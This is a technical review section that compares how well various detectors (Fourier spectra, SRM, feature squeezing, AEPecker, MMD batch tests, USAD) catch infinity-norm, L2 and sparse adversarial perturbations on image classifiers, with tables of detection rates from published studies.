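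The perturbations in that comparison differed greatly in size. Measured by total absolute change, FGSM's were 18 times as large as Carlini-Wagner's on CIFAR-10 and about 150 times as large on ImageNet, so the results don't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of size.

### Shrinking an infinity-norm attack

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, kept the norm fixed and varied the size of the perturbation. They ran AutoAttack under the infinity norm with limits from 8 grey levels down to half a grey level, and trained a new detector for each limit. The attacked classifiers were wide residual networks with ordinary training. Each detector classified the image's Fourier magnitudes with a random forest instead of the logistic regression.

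They report F1 scores and false-negative rates, which also determine the false-positive rate if the test set contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images:

false-positive rate = 2 · (true-positive rate) · (1/F1 − 1) − (false-negative rate)

The table includes false-positive rates calculated this way. All figures except ε are percentages.

| ε (grey levels) | CIFAR-10: attack succeeds | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged | ImageNet: attack succeeds | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged |
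|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 0.7 | 29 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.3 | 13 | 100 | 8.7 | 45 |
| 2 | 93.1 | 5.3 | 28 | 100 | 28.0 | 67 |
| 1 | 49.6 | 22.7 | 41 | 99.9 | 43.7 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 41 | 96.9 | 42.0 | 55 |

The most informative result is on ImageNet at one grey level, where the attack still fools the classifier on 99.9 per cent of images but the detector performs at about chance. It flags 56.3 per cent of attacked images and about 55 per cent of clean ones. At 8 grey levels, under the same norm, it caught more than 99 per cent of attacked images, so the difference is due to the size of the perturbation alone.

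The paper's abstract gives a detection accuracy of 99.3 per cent on ImageNet at 8/255, but this is the share of attacks caught. The detector also flags 29 per cent of clean images, so its average accuracy across attacked and clean images is about 85 per cent.

On CIFAR-10, the result at small ε is less clear, because AutoAttack at one grey level fools the classifier only half the time. The detector also still does better than chance there, catching 77 per cent of attacks while flagging 41 per cent of clean images. In a similar experiment in Lorenz's thesis, the AUCs fall from 0.99 at 8 grey levels to 0.90 at 2, 0.75 at 1 and 0.54 at half a grey level. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, they fall from 0.85 at 8 grey levels to 0.51 at 1.

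A perturbation of one grey level can be detected, since SRNet caught most FGSM images on ImageNet with even less perturbation energy. The Fourier detector had only about 1,200 attacked training images, each with about 150,000 magnitudes. It also discards the phases, which carry most of the information about how neighbouring pixels relate. So the sweep shows that small infinity-norm attacks can escape this kind of detector just as L2 attacks do, but a better pixel-domain detector can catch them.

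Each figure in the sweep comes from a detector trained at the same ε as the attacks it was tested on. When Lorenz tested a CIFAR-10 detector trained at 8 grey levels on attacks at one grey level, it missed about 90 per cent of them. Detectors trained at one grey level missed 93 to 98 per cent of attacks at 8. Apparently a detector learns to recognise perturbations of a particular size, so its training set should cover a range of sizes.

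### A minimum-norm attack under the infinity norm

Comparing AutoAttack's four attacks helps test the effect of the stopping rule, because three use the whole perturbation budget and the fourth, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues ran each attack separately on CIFAR-10, with the same infinity norm and limit of 8/255. With logistic regression, the image detector had an F1 of 0.94 and 0.91 on the two versions of PGD, 0.64 on Square Attack and 0.60 on FAB, which is below the 0.67 it would get by flagging every image.

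Lorenz's thesis repeats the comparison with AUCs and includes DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, both under L2, against the same kinds of classifier:

| Attack | Norm | Uses the whole budget? | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | Infinity | Yes | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| PGD, targeted | Infinity | Yes | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Square Attack | Infinity | Yes | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| FAB | Infinity | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |
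| DeepFool | L2 | No | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | No | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Although FAB uses the same norm as PGD, it is far more like DeepFool, which uses a different norm but also stops at the boundary. On ImageNet, the detector misses all three minimum-norm attacks. The differences between their CIFAR-10 scores probably mean little, because in another of the thesis's experiments DeepFool scored 0.63 and Carlini-Wagner 0.50.

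These experiments don't include an L2 attack with a large fixed budget. If perturbation size determines how easily an attack is detected, the Fourier detector should catch this one easily.

Size alone doesn't explain how easily an attack is detected. Square Attack changed pixel values by almost the full 8 grey levels on average, compared with about 6 for PGD, yet it was harder to detect. It builds its perturbation from stripes and square blocks at random positions. Blocks of constant colour have much of their energy in low frequencies, and the pattern differs from image to image, so a detector that relies on weak, high frequencies has less signal to use.

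### Is a budget of 8 grey levels too large?

RobustBench publicly ranks networks trained to resist attack, using AutoAttack to test them. Its best-known ranking, for CIFAR-10, allows infinity-norm perturbations of up to 8/255. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that this budget is "unrealistically strong", because even a simple detector would stop nearly all the attacks. Lorenz goes further in a thesis, calling for researchers to abandon the setting.

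Their argument uses a measure that counts an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and also gets past the detector:

attack success under detection = attack success rate × false-negative rate

In the epsilon sweep on CIFAR-10, the attack at one grey level fools the classifier on 49.6 per cent of images. The detector misses 22.7 per cent of those, so the attack both fools the classifier and escapes detection on 11.3 per cent of all images. This rate is 5.8 per cent at half a grey level and 0 at 8 grey levels. An attacker facing this detector therefore does best with a perturbation of intermediate size.

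The measure has a serious weakness because it ignores false alarms. A detector that flagged every image would reduce attack success under detection to zero. In the 2022 paper, a logistic regression missed only 0.33 per cent of DeepFool attacks on ImageNet images of 32 × 32 pixels, but its F1 was 0.666, so it must have flagged nearly every image. For a detector that guesses, the measure just reflects how often it flags an image. The detector that guessed on ImageNet missed 43.7 per cent of attacks, but it would miss about 95 per cent if its false-positive rate were held at 5 per cent.

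With that caution, these are the paper's percentages for a random forest on image magnitudes:

| Dataset | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 14.9 | 53.3 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 11.0 | 48.8 | 53.0 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 4.3 | 54.6 | 48.3 | 46.0 |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 0.7 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 41.3 |

On CIFAR-10, other attacks do better than AutoAttack against a detector, even when the attacker picks the best ε. Lorenz and colleagues draw this conclusion in general, but on ImageNet, AutoAttack with ε set to one grey level gets past the image detector about as often as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner do.

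Their conclusion holds better for a detector that uses the classifier's layers. On the 32 × 32 ImageNet images, AutoAttack at one grey level succeeded against that detector only 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.0 per cent for DeepFool and 51.3 per cent for Carlini-Wagner. Even at half a grey level, where the image detector's AUC was 0.50, the layer detector's was 0.85. This is probably because even half a grey level is several times the perturbation needed for the attack to succeed on ImageNet, so a change too small to detect in the pixels can still have a large effect inside the network.

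The budget is defensible because RobustBench tests whether a harmful perturbation exists within the limit, not whether anyone would notice it. It ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and that AutoAttack cannot make it mislabel within that limit. The limit also allows all smaller perturbations, so a network that truly resists every change of up to 8 grey levels also resists every change of up to one.

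This justifies 8/255 as a test of worst-case error. It doesn't make the ranking a guide to attacks that stay hidden, because a network could do badly at 8 grey levels and well at one, and Scionis and colleagues found that the order of defences changes with ε. It also doesn't justify using AutoAttack at 8/255 to test detectors that protect ordinary networks.

The results differ for classifiers hardened by training on attacked images. Lorenz tested one such network from RobustBench on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled it on only 27 per cent of images, and the image detector separated those from clean images with an AUC of 0.98. DeepFool, which has no limit on perturbation size, still fooled it every time. The detector's AUC on DeepFool was 0.69, slightly higher than the 0.63 for an ordinary network, probably because the attack must make larger changes to fool a hardened network.

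### Larger images

The second part of the case against the benchmark concerns image size. Lorenz and colleagues attacked the same kind of network on ImageNet photographs and on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, at three resolutions. Attacks that follow the sign of the gradient became easier to detect as the images grew. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner did not. These are the AUCs from Lorenz's thesis, for image magnitudes and a random forest:

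| Attack | ImageNet 32 | ImageNet 64 | ImageNet 128 | CelebA-HQ 32 | CelebA-HQ 64 | CelebA-HQ 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| BIM | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| AutoAttack | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepFool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

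The linear model predicted this difference between attacks with a fixed ε and attacks that stop at the decision boundary. On the portraits, the L2 attacks even became slightly harder to detect as the resolution rose from 32 to 64 pixels. On ImageNet they could not become harder to detect, because the detector already did no better than chance at the lowest resolution.

The benefit of larger images disappears when ε is small. For AutoAttack on ImageNet at 2 grey levels, the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 at all three resolutions. The noise model gives the same result for a defender who doesn't know each photograph's noise level.

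The number of pixels may not be the only cause of the improvement at 8 grey levels, because Lorenz and colleagues made the smaller portraits by shrinking large ones. Brightness changes more gradually from one pixel to the next in a face of 128 × 128 pixels than in the same face at 32 × 32, so the larger version is weaker at high frequencies, where the perturbation shows. An experimenter could separate the two effects by cutting small patches from the large portraits, which would reduce the number of pixels without making brightness change more abruptly between them.

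### RobustBench and frequency detectors in 2026

The budget of 8/255 is still used despite the criticism. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 hardened networks in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255, compared with 20 in the L2 ranking at 0.5. The most robust network at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.3 per cent, up from 66.6 per cent for the leader in June 2021. The newest networks in either ranking date from 2024. RobustBench's ImageNet ranking uses 4/255. At that budget, the Fourier detector of 2021 flagged 45 per cent of clean images.

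Recent detectors use far fewer features. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces an image to 51 numbers. Nine describe its Fourier spectrum, such as the share of energy at low, medium and high frequencies, and most of the others describe the strength and direction of edges. Small classifiers using these features were 97.8 to 99.75 per cent accurate when trained and tested on the same attack, and 86.2 to 99.6 per cent accurate on attacks not seen in training. The attacks included FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

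Those results on Carlini-Wagner are far better than any Fourier detector achieved in 2021. They may show that edge features add information missing from the spectrum. But the comparison is fair only if the perturbations have similar L2 norms.

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* measures fine detail from differences between nearby pixels rather than with a Fourier transform. In a test on a photograph of peppers, with ε at 16 grey levels, FGSM raised the detector's statistic to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. PGD leaves a weaker trace at the same ε because it changes many pixel values by less than the limit. This ε is twice RobustBench's, so this is an easy test for the detector.

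*Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, 2026) applies the approach to a different kind of attack, in which the adversary alters the weights of a super-resolver (a network that enlarges and sharpens images) so that its output images fool a later classifier. No norm limits the perturbation. The detector averages the squared Fourier magnitudes over rings of similar frequency, which leaves 256 numbers per image.

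Reid and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.997 on two of three super-resolver designs and 0.926 on the third, SRCNN. The *SpectralDefense* detector that uses image magnitudes scored between 0.95 and 0.98, and the one that uses phases was again close to chance. On the first two designs, the evidence of an attack was mostly increased power at the highest frequencies. Attacked SRCNN images had slightly less power there than clean ones. When Reid and colleagues left SRCNN out of the training set, their detector labelled every attacked SRCNN image as clean.

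## Sparse attacks: few pixels, large changes

The Fourier and steganalysis detectors add up weak evidence from the whole image, which works best when an attack changes most pixels. An L0 attack leaves almost every pixel unchanged and changes a few by a large amount. Some detectors catch L0 attacks more easily than infinity-norm and L2 attacks, and others less easily, so L0 has no fixed place in a ranking of norms by detectability.

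In *GreedyFool*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested attacks against Inception v3 on two pixel-domain detectors: SRM and a convolutional network trained to separate attacked images from clean ones. Their own attack, also called GreedyFool, adds the pixels with the largest gradients to the perturbation until the label changes, then removes any that aren't needed. *SparseFool* (2018) introduced the other sparse attack in the table.

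| Attack | Norm | Pixels changed, of 89,401 | Largest change (grey levels) | SRM detection rate | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 1 | Infinity | 80,372 | 1 | 99.4% | 86.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 26,943 | 5 | 94.8% | 78.8% |
| SparseFool | Sparse | 81 | 255 | 74.4% | 97.7% |
| GreedyFool | Sparse | 27 | 255 | 61.5% | 94.0% |

SRM does worst on the two sparse attacks, and the network does best on them.

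### Isolated pixels and their neighbours

Suppose an attack changes 13 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the average for the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. A histogram of the image's red channel counts 1,024 values, and the attack changes at most 13 of them, or 1.3 per cent. The new values are mostly near 0 or 255, but many clean photographs also have such values, in black shadows and white clouds. A histogram also ignores position, so it can't show that a white pixel is in the middle of a dark coat.

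A comparison with neighbouring pixels does show this. Here is a smooth patch in which an attack has changed the middle pixel from 100 to 250:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 99 | 100 |
| 102 | 250 | 98 |
| 100 | 101 | 99 |

The value predicted from the four adjacent pixels is 100, so the residual is 150 grey levels, or 30 standard deviations if σ is 5. The altered pixel also shifts the predictions for its four neighbours by about 37 grey levels each. This large residual is a single point, whereas those along an object's outline usually form a line.

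SRM also compares neighbouring pixels, but it then counts the results over the whole image, much like a histogram. In the simplest version, each altered pixel affects five horizontal groups of residuals, so GreedyFool's 27 pixels affect about 135 groups out of 88,000. Because SRM rounds the residuals, a change of 150 grey levels may count the same as a change of 10. A convolutional network can learn to respond strongly to a single bright dot wherever it occurs.

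The total energy of a perturbation is a poor guide to how easily a sparse attack is detected. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues measured an average L2 length of 2.1 for the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack and 0.29 for the L2 version with the same targets. The L0 perturbations had about 53 times the energy, as one would expect, because concentrating a change in a few values takes more energy. Sparse attacks are still harder to detect with SRM.

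### AEPecker

AEPecker, from *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018), is a four-step detector designed for L0 attacks. It is based on the observation that the altered pixels tend to be scattered and have extreme values.

1. Scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and mark those below a threshold α or above a threshold β in each colour channel. A high value counts only if at least one of the pixel's other two channels is no higher than 0.7, which leaves out bright skies.
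2. Discard any connected region of marked pixels that is larger than a few pixels, since it probably belongs to the picture.
3. Fill in the remaining marked values from their surroundings, a technique called inpainting.
4. Compare the image before and after with a Siamese network, which consists of two copies of one small network with identical weights.

In one example, an attack changes a pixel's red, green and blue values from (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96). With β set to 0.8, AEPecker marks and replaces only the blue value.

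Inpainting also alters some clean images, for instance by removing a small highlight, so a difference between the two versions does not prove an attack. The Siamese network learns which differences matter. If D is the Euclidean distance between the outputs of its two copies, training minimises

loss = ½(1 − Y)·D² + ½Y·max(0, m − D)²

where Y is 0 for a clean image and 1 for an attacked one. The loss pulls the outputs together for clean images and pushes them at least a distance m apart for attacked ones. The detector never uses the attacked classifier.

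Zuo and colleagues trained each detector on 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images and tested it on 1,000 of each. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

| | Carlini-Wagner L0 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, trained on the same attack | 97.1 | 99.7 |
| Clean images flagged | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Attacks detected, trained on the other attack | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Correct labels after inpainting | 87.3 | 96.1 |
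| Correct labels after a median filter | 79.8 | 85.3 |

The detector transfers well between the two attacks, even though they targeted different classifiers. This is probably because isolated extreme pixels look much alike whichever attack made them. X-Ensemble, by contrast, failed on L2 attacks when trained only on FGSM. Zuo and colleagues give no false-positive rates for the transfer tests, so the 99.4 per cent detection rate doesn't show that training on the other attack helps. A detector trained on both attacks caught 98.4 and 99.5 per cent of their adversarial images and flagged 2.0 per cent of clean images.

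The last two rows show how often the classifier gave the correct label after a filter had cleaned the attacked image. Each inpainting figure uses the thresholds that worked best for that attack. For JSMA, the best α was 0, so AEPecker marked only bright values. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.8, the classifier correctly labelled 86.5 per cent of the cleaned Carlini-Wagner images but only 77.3 per cent of the JSMA ones. A defender who didn't know which attack had been used would have to compromise on the thresholds.

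Detection depends little on the inpainting. When Zuo and colleagues instead reduced the number of colour levels, which leaves the extreme pixels in place, the detector still caught more than 99 per cent of both attacks, with 2.1 per cent false positives. They attribute this to the Siamese design, which compares two versions of the image. A plain network without that comparison might do nearly as well, though, since the one Dong and colleagues trained was 97.7 per cent accurate on SparseFool.

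### Bit-depth reduction and median smoothing

Feature squeezing also uses a simplified copy of the image, but it compares the classifier's predictions for the two versions. Xu and colleagues sum the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities to get a score from 0 to 2. They set the threshold so that no more than 5 per cent of the clean training images exceed it.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a smaller set of values. Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 values, spaced 17 grey levels apart. A change of 2 grey levels usually disappears, but about one time in eight it moves the pixel to the next value. A change of 166 grey levels, the average maximum for the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on CIFAR-10, survives almost intact.

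Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. In the 3 × 3 patch above, the nine values in order are 98, 99, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 and 250. The median is 100, so the altered pixel returns to its original value. Averaging would have changed it to about 117. Photographers have long used median filters to remove "salt-and-pepper" noise, scattered black and white dots that look much like an L0 perturbation.

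The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that each filter detected on its own. The Carlini-Wagner attacks and JSMA targeted the class after the correct one in the list of classes. Each figure comes from about 50 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST, 1 bit | MNIST, 3 × 3 median | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | ImageNet, 4 bits | ImageNet, 2 × 2 median |
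|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Infinity | 100 | 39 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 36 |
| BIM | Infinity | 98 | 11 | 15 | 55 | 9 | 42 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Infinity | 100 | 81 | 81 | 98 | 81 | 96 |
| DeepFool | L2 | – | – | 64 | 72 | 38 | 71 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 100 | 82 | 94 | 98 | 92 | 89 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 56 | 89 | 19 | 98 | 73 | 98 |
| JSMA | L0 | 100 | 97 | 4 | 84 | – | – |

The contrast is clearest on CIFAR-10, where bit-depth reduction catches 94 per cent of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attacks but 19 per cent of the L0 ones. Median smoothing catches 98 per cent of both. On MNIST, reducing each pixel to one bit makes pixels darker than mid-grey black and all others white. This removes even a change of 0.3 from most of a black background, but it leaves a white dot unchanged.

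JSMA on MNIST seems to be an exception, because the one-bit filter detects every attack but restores the correct label in only half of them. The filter hardly changes the classifier's confidence on clean digits, so Xu and colleagues could set the detection threshold at just 0.0005, low enough for even a slight change in confidence to reveal an attack.

Median smoothing works less well when altered pixels lie close together. A 2 × 2 window removes a single outlier but not two white pixels, because Xu and colleagues use the larger of the two middle values as the median. On CIFAR-10, JSMA changed 7.9 per cent of the pixels and Carlini-Wagner changed 1.9 per cent. If the positions were random, a window with one altered pixel would contain another about 22 per cent of the time for JSMA and 6 per cent for Carlini-Wagner. This difference may partly explain why the detection rate was 84 per cent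 for JSMA and 98 per cent for Carlini-Wagner.

FGSM and BIM are the hardest attacks for these filters to detect on colour images, although they are the easiest for most pixel-domain detectors. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the two attacks make larger perturbations. That could be true of FGSM, but BIM's perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an L2 length of 0.37, compared with 0.45 for the Carlini-Wagner infinity-norm attack. The stopping rule is a more likely cause. BIM needed only to reach any wrong class, but it kept perturbing the image after it got there, so a little smoothing wasn't enough to restore the original class.

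Xu and colleagues therefore combine filters and use the highest score. On CIFAR-10, the best combination detected 84.5 per cent of all successful attacks, with a false-positive rate of 4.9 per cent. It used a reduction to 5-bit colour, a 2 × 2 median filter and a non-local filter, which averages similar patches from a wider area. On its own, the non-local filter detected only 8 per cent of the Carlini-Wagner L0 attacks, perhaps because a patch with a bright dot has few similar patches to average with.

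### One-pixel attacks

A one-pixel attack changes the fewest pixels possible. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017), which introduced the attack, nevertheless predicts that it will not be much harder to detect than other L0 attacks.

In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) tested a detector on CIFAR-10 that subtracts a denoised copy from the image and passes the residual to a small neural network. They had trained the network on altered rectangles, not single pixels, and expected it to do poorly on single-pixel changes. The detector still caught 60 per cent of the successful one-pixel attacks.

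They then added a second rule, which flags an image if the classifier's two highest logits are less than 3 apart. Only two of the 300 successful attacks escaped both tests. Changing one pixel rarely moves an image far past the decision boundary, and only 300 of 2,700 targeted attempts succeeded. The second rule also flags clean images that are hard to classify. Raising the required gap to 8 brought the false-positive rate to 17 per cent.

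### Sparse attacks with small changes

Zuo and colleagues call large changes to individual pixels an "inherent limitation" of L0 attacks. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the Carlini-Wagner attack gave extreme values to about 90 per cent of the pixels it altered. When they searched for solutions that kept that share below 80 per cent, they succeeded only 5 per cent of the time. But they were still minimising the number of altered pixels, and an attacker who accepts more altered pixels can make each change much smaller.

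GreedyFool shows the exchange directly. Dong and colleagues ran it on ImageNet photographs with four limits on the change to any value:

| Limit (grey levels) | Median pixels changed | L2 length | SRM detection rate | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 2.66 | 61.5% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 222.5 | 0.51 | 54.0% | 67.9% |
| 5 | 472 | 0.36 | 54.3% | 59.8% |
| 2.5 | 1,121 | 0.28 | 57.2% | 50.0% |

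The attack succeeded on every image at all four limits. At the tightest limit, it changed about 1.3 per cent of the pixels, and the network detected it no better than chance. SRM was probably not far above chance. BIM with a similar limit of 2 grey levels changed 83,420 pixels, and the network was 96.4 per cent accurate at detecting it. The two perturbations have nearly the same infinity norm, but BIM's has about 21 times the energy.

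An image may contain a trace even if a detector's accuracy is 50 per cent. SRNet, which caught most L2 PGD images, might find one in these images too.

Detection also depends on which pixels the attack changes. GreedyFool uses a neural network to map where changes would be most noticeable, and avoids the worst 30 per cent of positions. With changes limited to 10 grey levels, using the map lowered the detecting network's accuracy from 75 to 68 per cent, even though the attack had to change more pixels.

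*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses a simpler rule to limit how much each pixel value can change. It measures how much the image varies across the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, then across the pixel and its two vertical neighbours. The smaller variation sets the limit. A pixel in a uniform sky can't change, and neither can one on a perfectly straight vertical or horizontal edge, because the image doesn't vary along the edge.

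A single limit on the size of changes across the whole image did not hide the attacks, because even small changes showed up against a plain background. With limits that varied across the image, the attacks were almost invisible in the examples. However, they altered more pixels, 2.7 per cent of one photograph instead of 0.04 per cent, and succeeded only 50 to 70 per cent of the time against ordinary classifiers.

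*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) and *SAIF* (2022) also limit both the number of pixels changed and the size of each change. AEPecker's mask would miss most of these changes, since moving a mid-grey pixel by 10 grey levels doesn't make it extreme. Large changes come from minimising the pixel count alone, which sparse attacks don't have to do.

### Patches

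A patch attack also changes a small part of the image, but the altered pixels form one connected region, such as a sticker on a road sign. Methods that look for isolated pixels can therefore fail. AEPecker discards large connected regions, and a median filter's window inside a patch contains only altered pixels.

Arvinte and colleagues built their residual detector for patches and tested it on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD inside rectangles of up to 8 × 8 pixels. The detector's AUC rose from 0.93 when values could change by 8 grey levels to 0.98 at 16 and above 0.999 at 64. Over the same range, the AUC of a simple detector that used only the classifier's confidence fell from 0.89 to 0.61, presumably because stronger patches push the image further into the wrong class.

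An attacker can also evade detection by choosing where to place the patch. When Arvinte and colleagues let the attacker try every location for an unrestricted patch, 92 per cent of images had at least one where the patch escaped detection.

### Sparse attacks and detectors in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent attacks with a fixed pixel budget still use extreme values. The standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS and lets each altered pixel take any value. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduced a single attack that roughly matches or beats sparse-AutoAttack in 17 of 18 settings. It sets every colour channel of each newly altered pixel to its minimum or maximum, depending on the sign of the gradient. This should produce the kind of isolated dots that median smoothing removes.

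Other sparse attacks also limit the size of the changes. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) can limit how many single values, pixels or groups of pixels change, and also controls how much each pixel changes. A detector tested only on sparse-AutoAttack could easily miss this kind of attack.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies and describes defences that repair suspicious pixels, detect attacks, transform the input or harden the classifier. The studies use different datasets, classifiers and attack settings, so Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking the published success rates.

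*USAD* (2026) reports some of the best recent detection results on sparse attacks. Its method detected essentially every Sparse-PGD attack in nearly all settings, with budgets from 10 to 100 pixels. However, it tests a batch of images together, which is easier than deciding whether one particular image is an attack.

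## Batch tests and feature-based detectors under both norms

A detector that tests one image at a time may miss a small perturbation because photographs vary so much. Testing many images together averages out some of that variation, while examining a model's features can reveal a perturbation that is hard to detect in the pixels. Both approaches can catch L2 attacks that simple pixel statistics miss, but few experiments compare the norms at equal perturbation sizes.

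### The two-sample test

A two-sample test compares a batch of suspect images with a set of clean ones to check whether both could have come from the same source. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) introduced this approach to the field in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. Their test detected groups of 10 to 100 adversarial inputs with high confidence.

They measured the difference between the two groups by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

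MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are clean images, y and y′ are suspect ones, E is an average over pairs, and k measures how similar two images are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖₂² / 2b²), which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant b sets how quickly it falls. If similarity averages 0.60 for pairs within each group and 0.55 for pairs across the groups, then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.10 = 0.10. If both groups come from the same source, the expected value is 0.

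Even two clean groups differ a little by chance, so the test needs a threshold. A permutation test sets one by pooling all the images, splitting them at random into two new groups and recalculating the MMD, many times. If the original MMD is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled values, the test flags the batch. This limits false alarms to about 5 per cent of clean batches, whatever the images look like.

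Under the noise model, testing images in batches makes attacks easier to detect. On a 32 × 32 colour image, a perturbation of L2 length 0.10 shifts the energy statistic by 0.33 standard deviations, so at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent the energy test detects 9 per cent of attacked images. Averaging the statistic over 50 images divides its standard deviation by √50, or about 7, so the shift becomes 2.3 standard deviations and the test detects 75 per cent of attacked batches. At a length of 0.15, the detection rate rises from 18 per cent for single images to nearly 100 per cent for batches.

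Batching helps little when the statistic is very weak, though. If the defender doesn't know each photograph's noise level, the same perturbation of length 0.15 raises the average squared residual by 2 per cent, while that residual might vary by 50 per cent among clean photographs. The shift is then 0.04 standard deviations, and catching 95 per cent of attacked batches would take about 6,800 images per batch. Recent tests therefore compare the attacked classifier's features, which respond more strongly to an attack than average pixel statistics do.

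### Spread and stability in a batch

*USAD* takes features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and replaces their MMD with two other measures. According to the paper, MMD mostly detects shifts in the average features, but attacks also change how widely the features spread and how stable they are.

Variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the spreads of the clean and suspect groups. With a Gaussian kernel, a group's spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs in the group. For example, a clean group with an average similarity of 0.6 has a spread of 0.4. If the suspect group has a spread of 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.01.

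Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures the change in stability. The detector adds random Gaussian noise to each image several times, records how the features vary together, and applies the MMD formula to the results. In a test with a simple two-dimensional classifier, moving the suspect points closer to the decision boundary raised this measure but left the variance discrepancy near zero. The measure should therefore help detect minimum-norm attacks, but it can also rise for images deep inside the wrong class if their features are unusually stable.

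USAD combines the two measures, giving less weight to information they share, and uses a permutation test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Its power is the fraction of attacked batches it flags.

The main experiments attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with fixed budgets under both norms, which most of the earlier studies did not compare. The paper gives some of its L2 limits as numbers without units, such as 64. These limits apply to the length of the whole perturbation, measured in grey levels, so 64 means 64/255, or about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. The 64 can't already be on that scale, because even changing a CIFAR-10 image from all black to all white gives a length of only √3,072 ≈ 55.

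The table gives both kinds of limit as L2 lengths. Each batch contains 50 attacked images, all of which fooled the classifier. A dash marks a result that the paper shows only in a graph.

| Limit | Greatest L2 length | AutoAttack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm, 1 grey level | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Infinity norm, 2 grey levels | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
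| Infinity norm, 3 grey levels | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infinity norm, 4 grey levels | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L2, 48/255 | 0.19 | About 1 | About 1 | – | – |
| L2, 64/255 | 0.25 | About 1 | About 1 | Over 0.95 | Near 1 |

When the perturbations have similar L2 lengths, L2 attacks are easier to detect than infinity-norm attacks, which reverses the usual pattern. AutoAttack under L2 at 48/255 has at most three-quarters of the energy that an infinity-norm attack can have at one grey level, yet USAD flags almost every L2 batch and only 30 per cent of the infinity-norm batches.

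One reason may be that an L2 attack changes the classifier's score more than an infinity-norm attack of the same length. In the linear model with Gaussian weights, it moves the score 1.25 times as far. This larger effect should be easier to detect from the classifier's features, but it seems too small to explain the whole gap for AutoAttack. The results also vary between runs. In three of the paper's experiments with PGD at one grey level, USAD's power was 0.66, 0.77 and 0.80.

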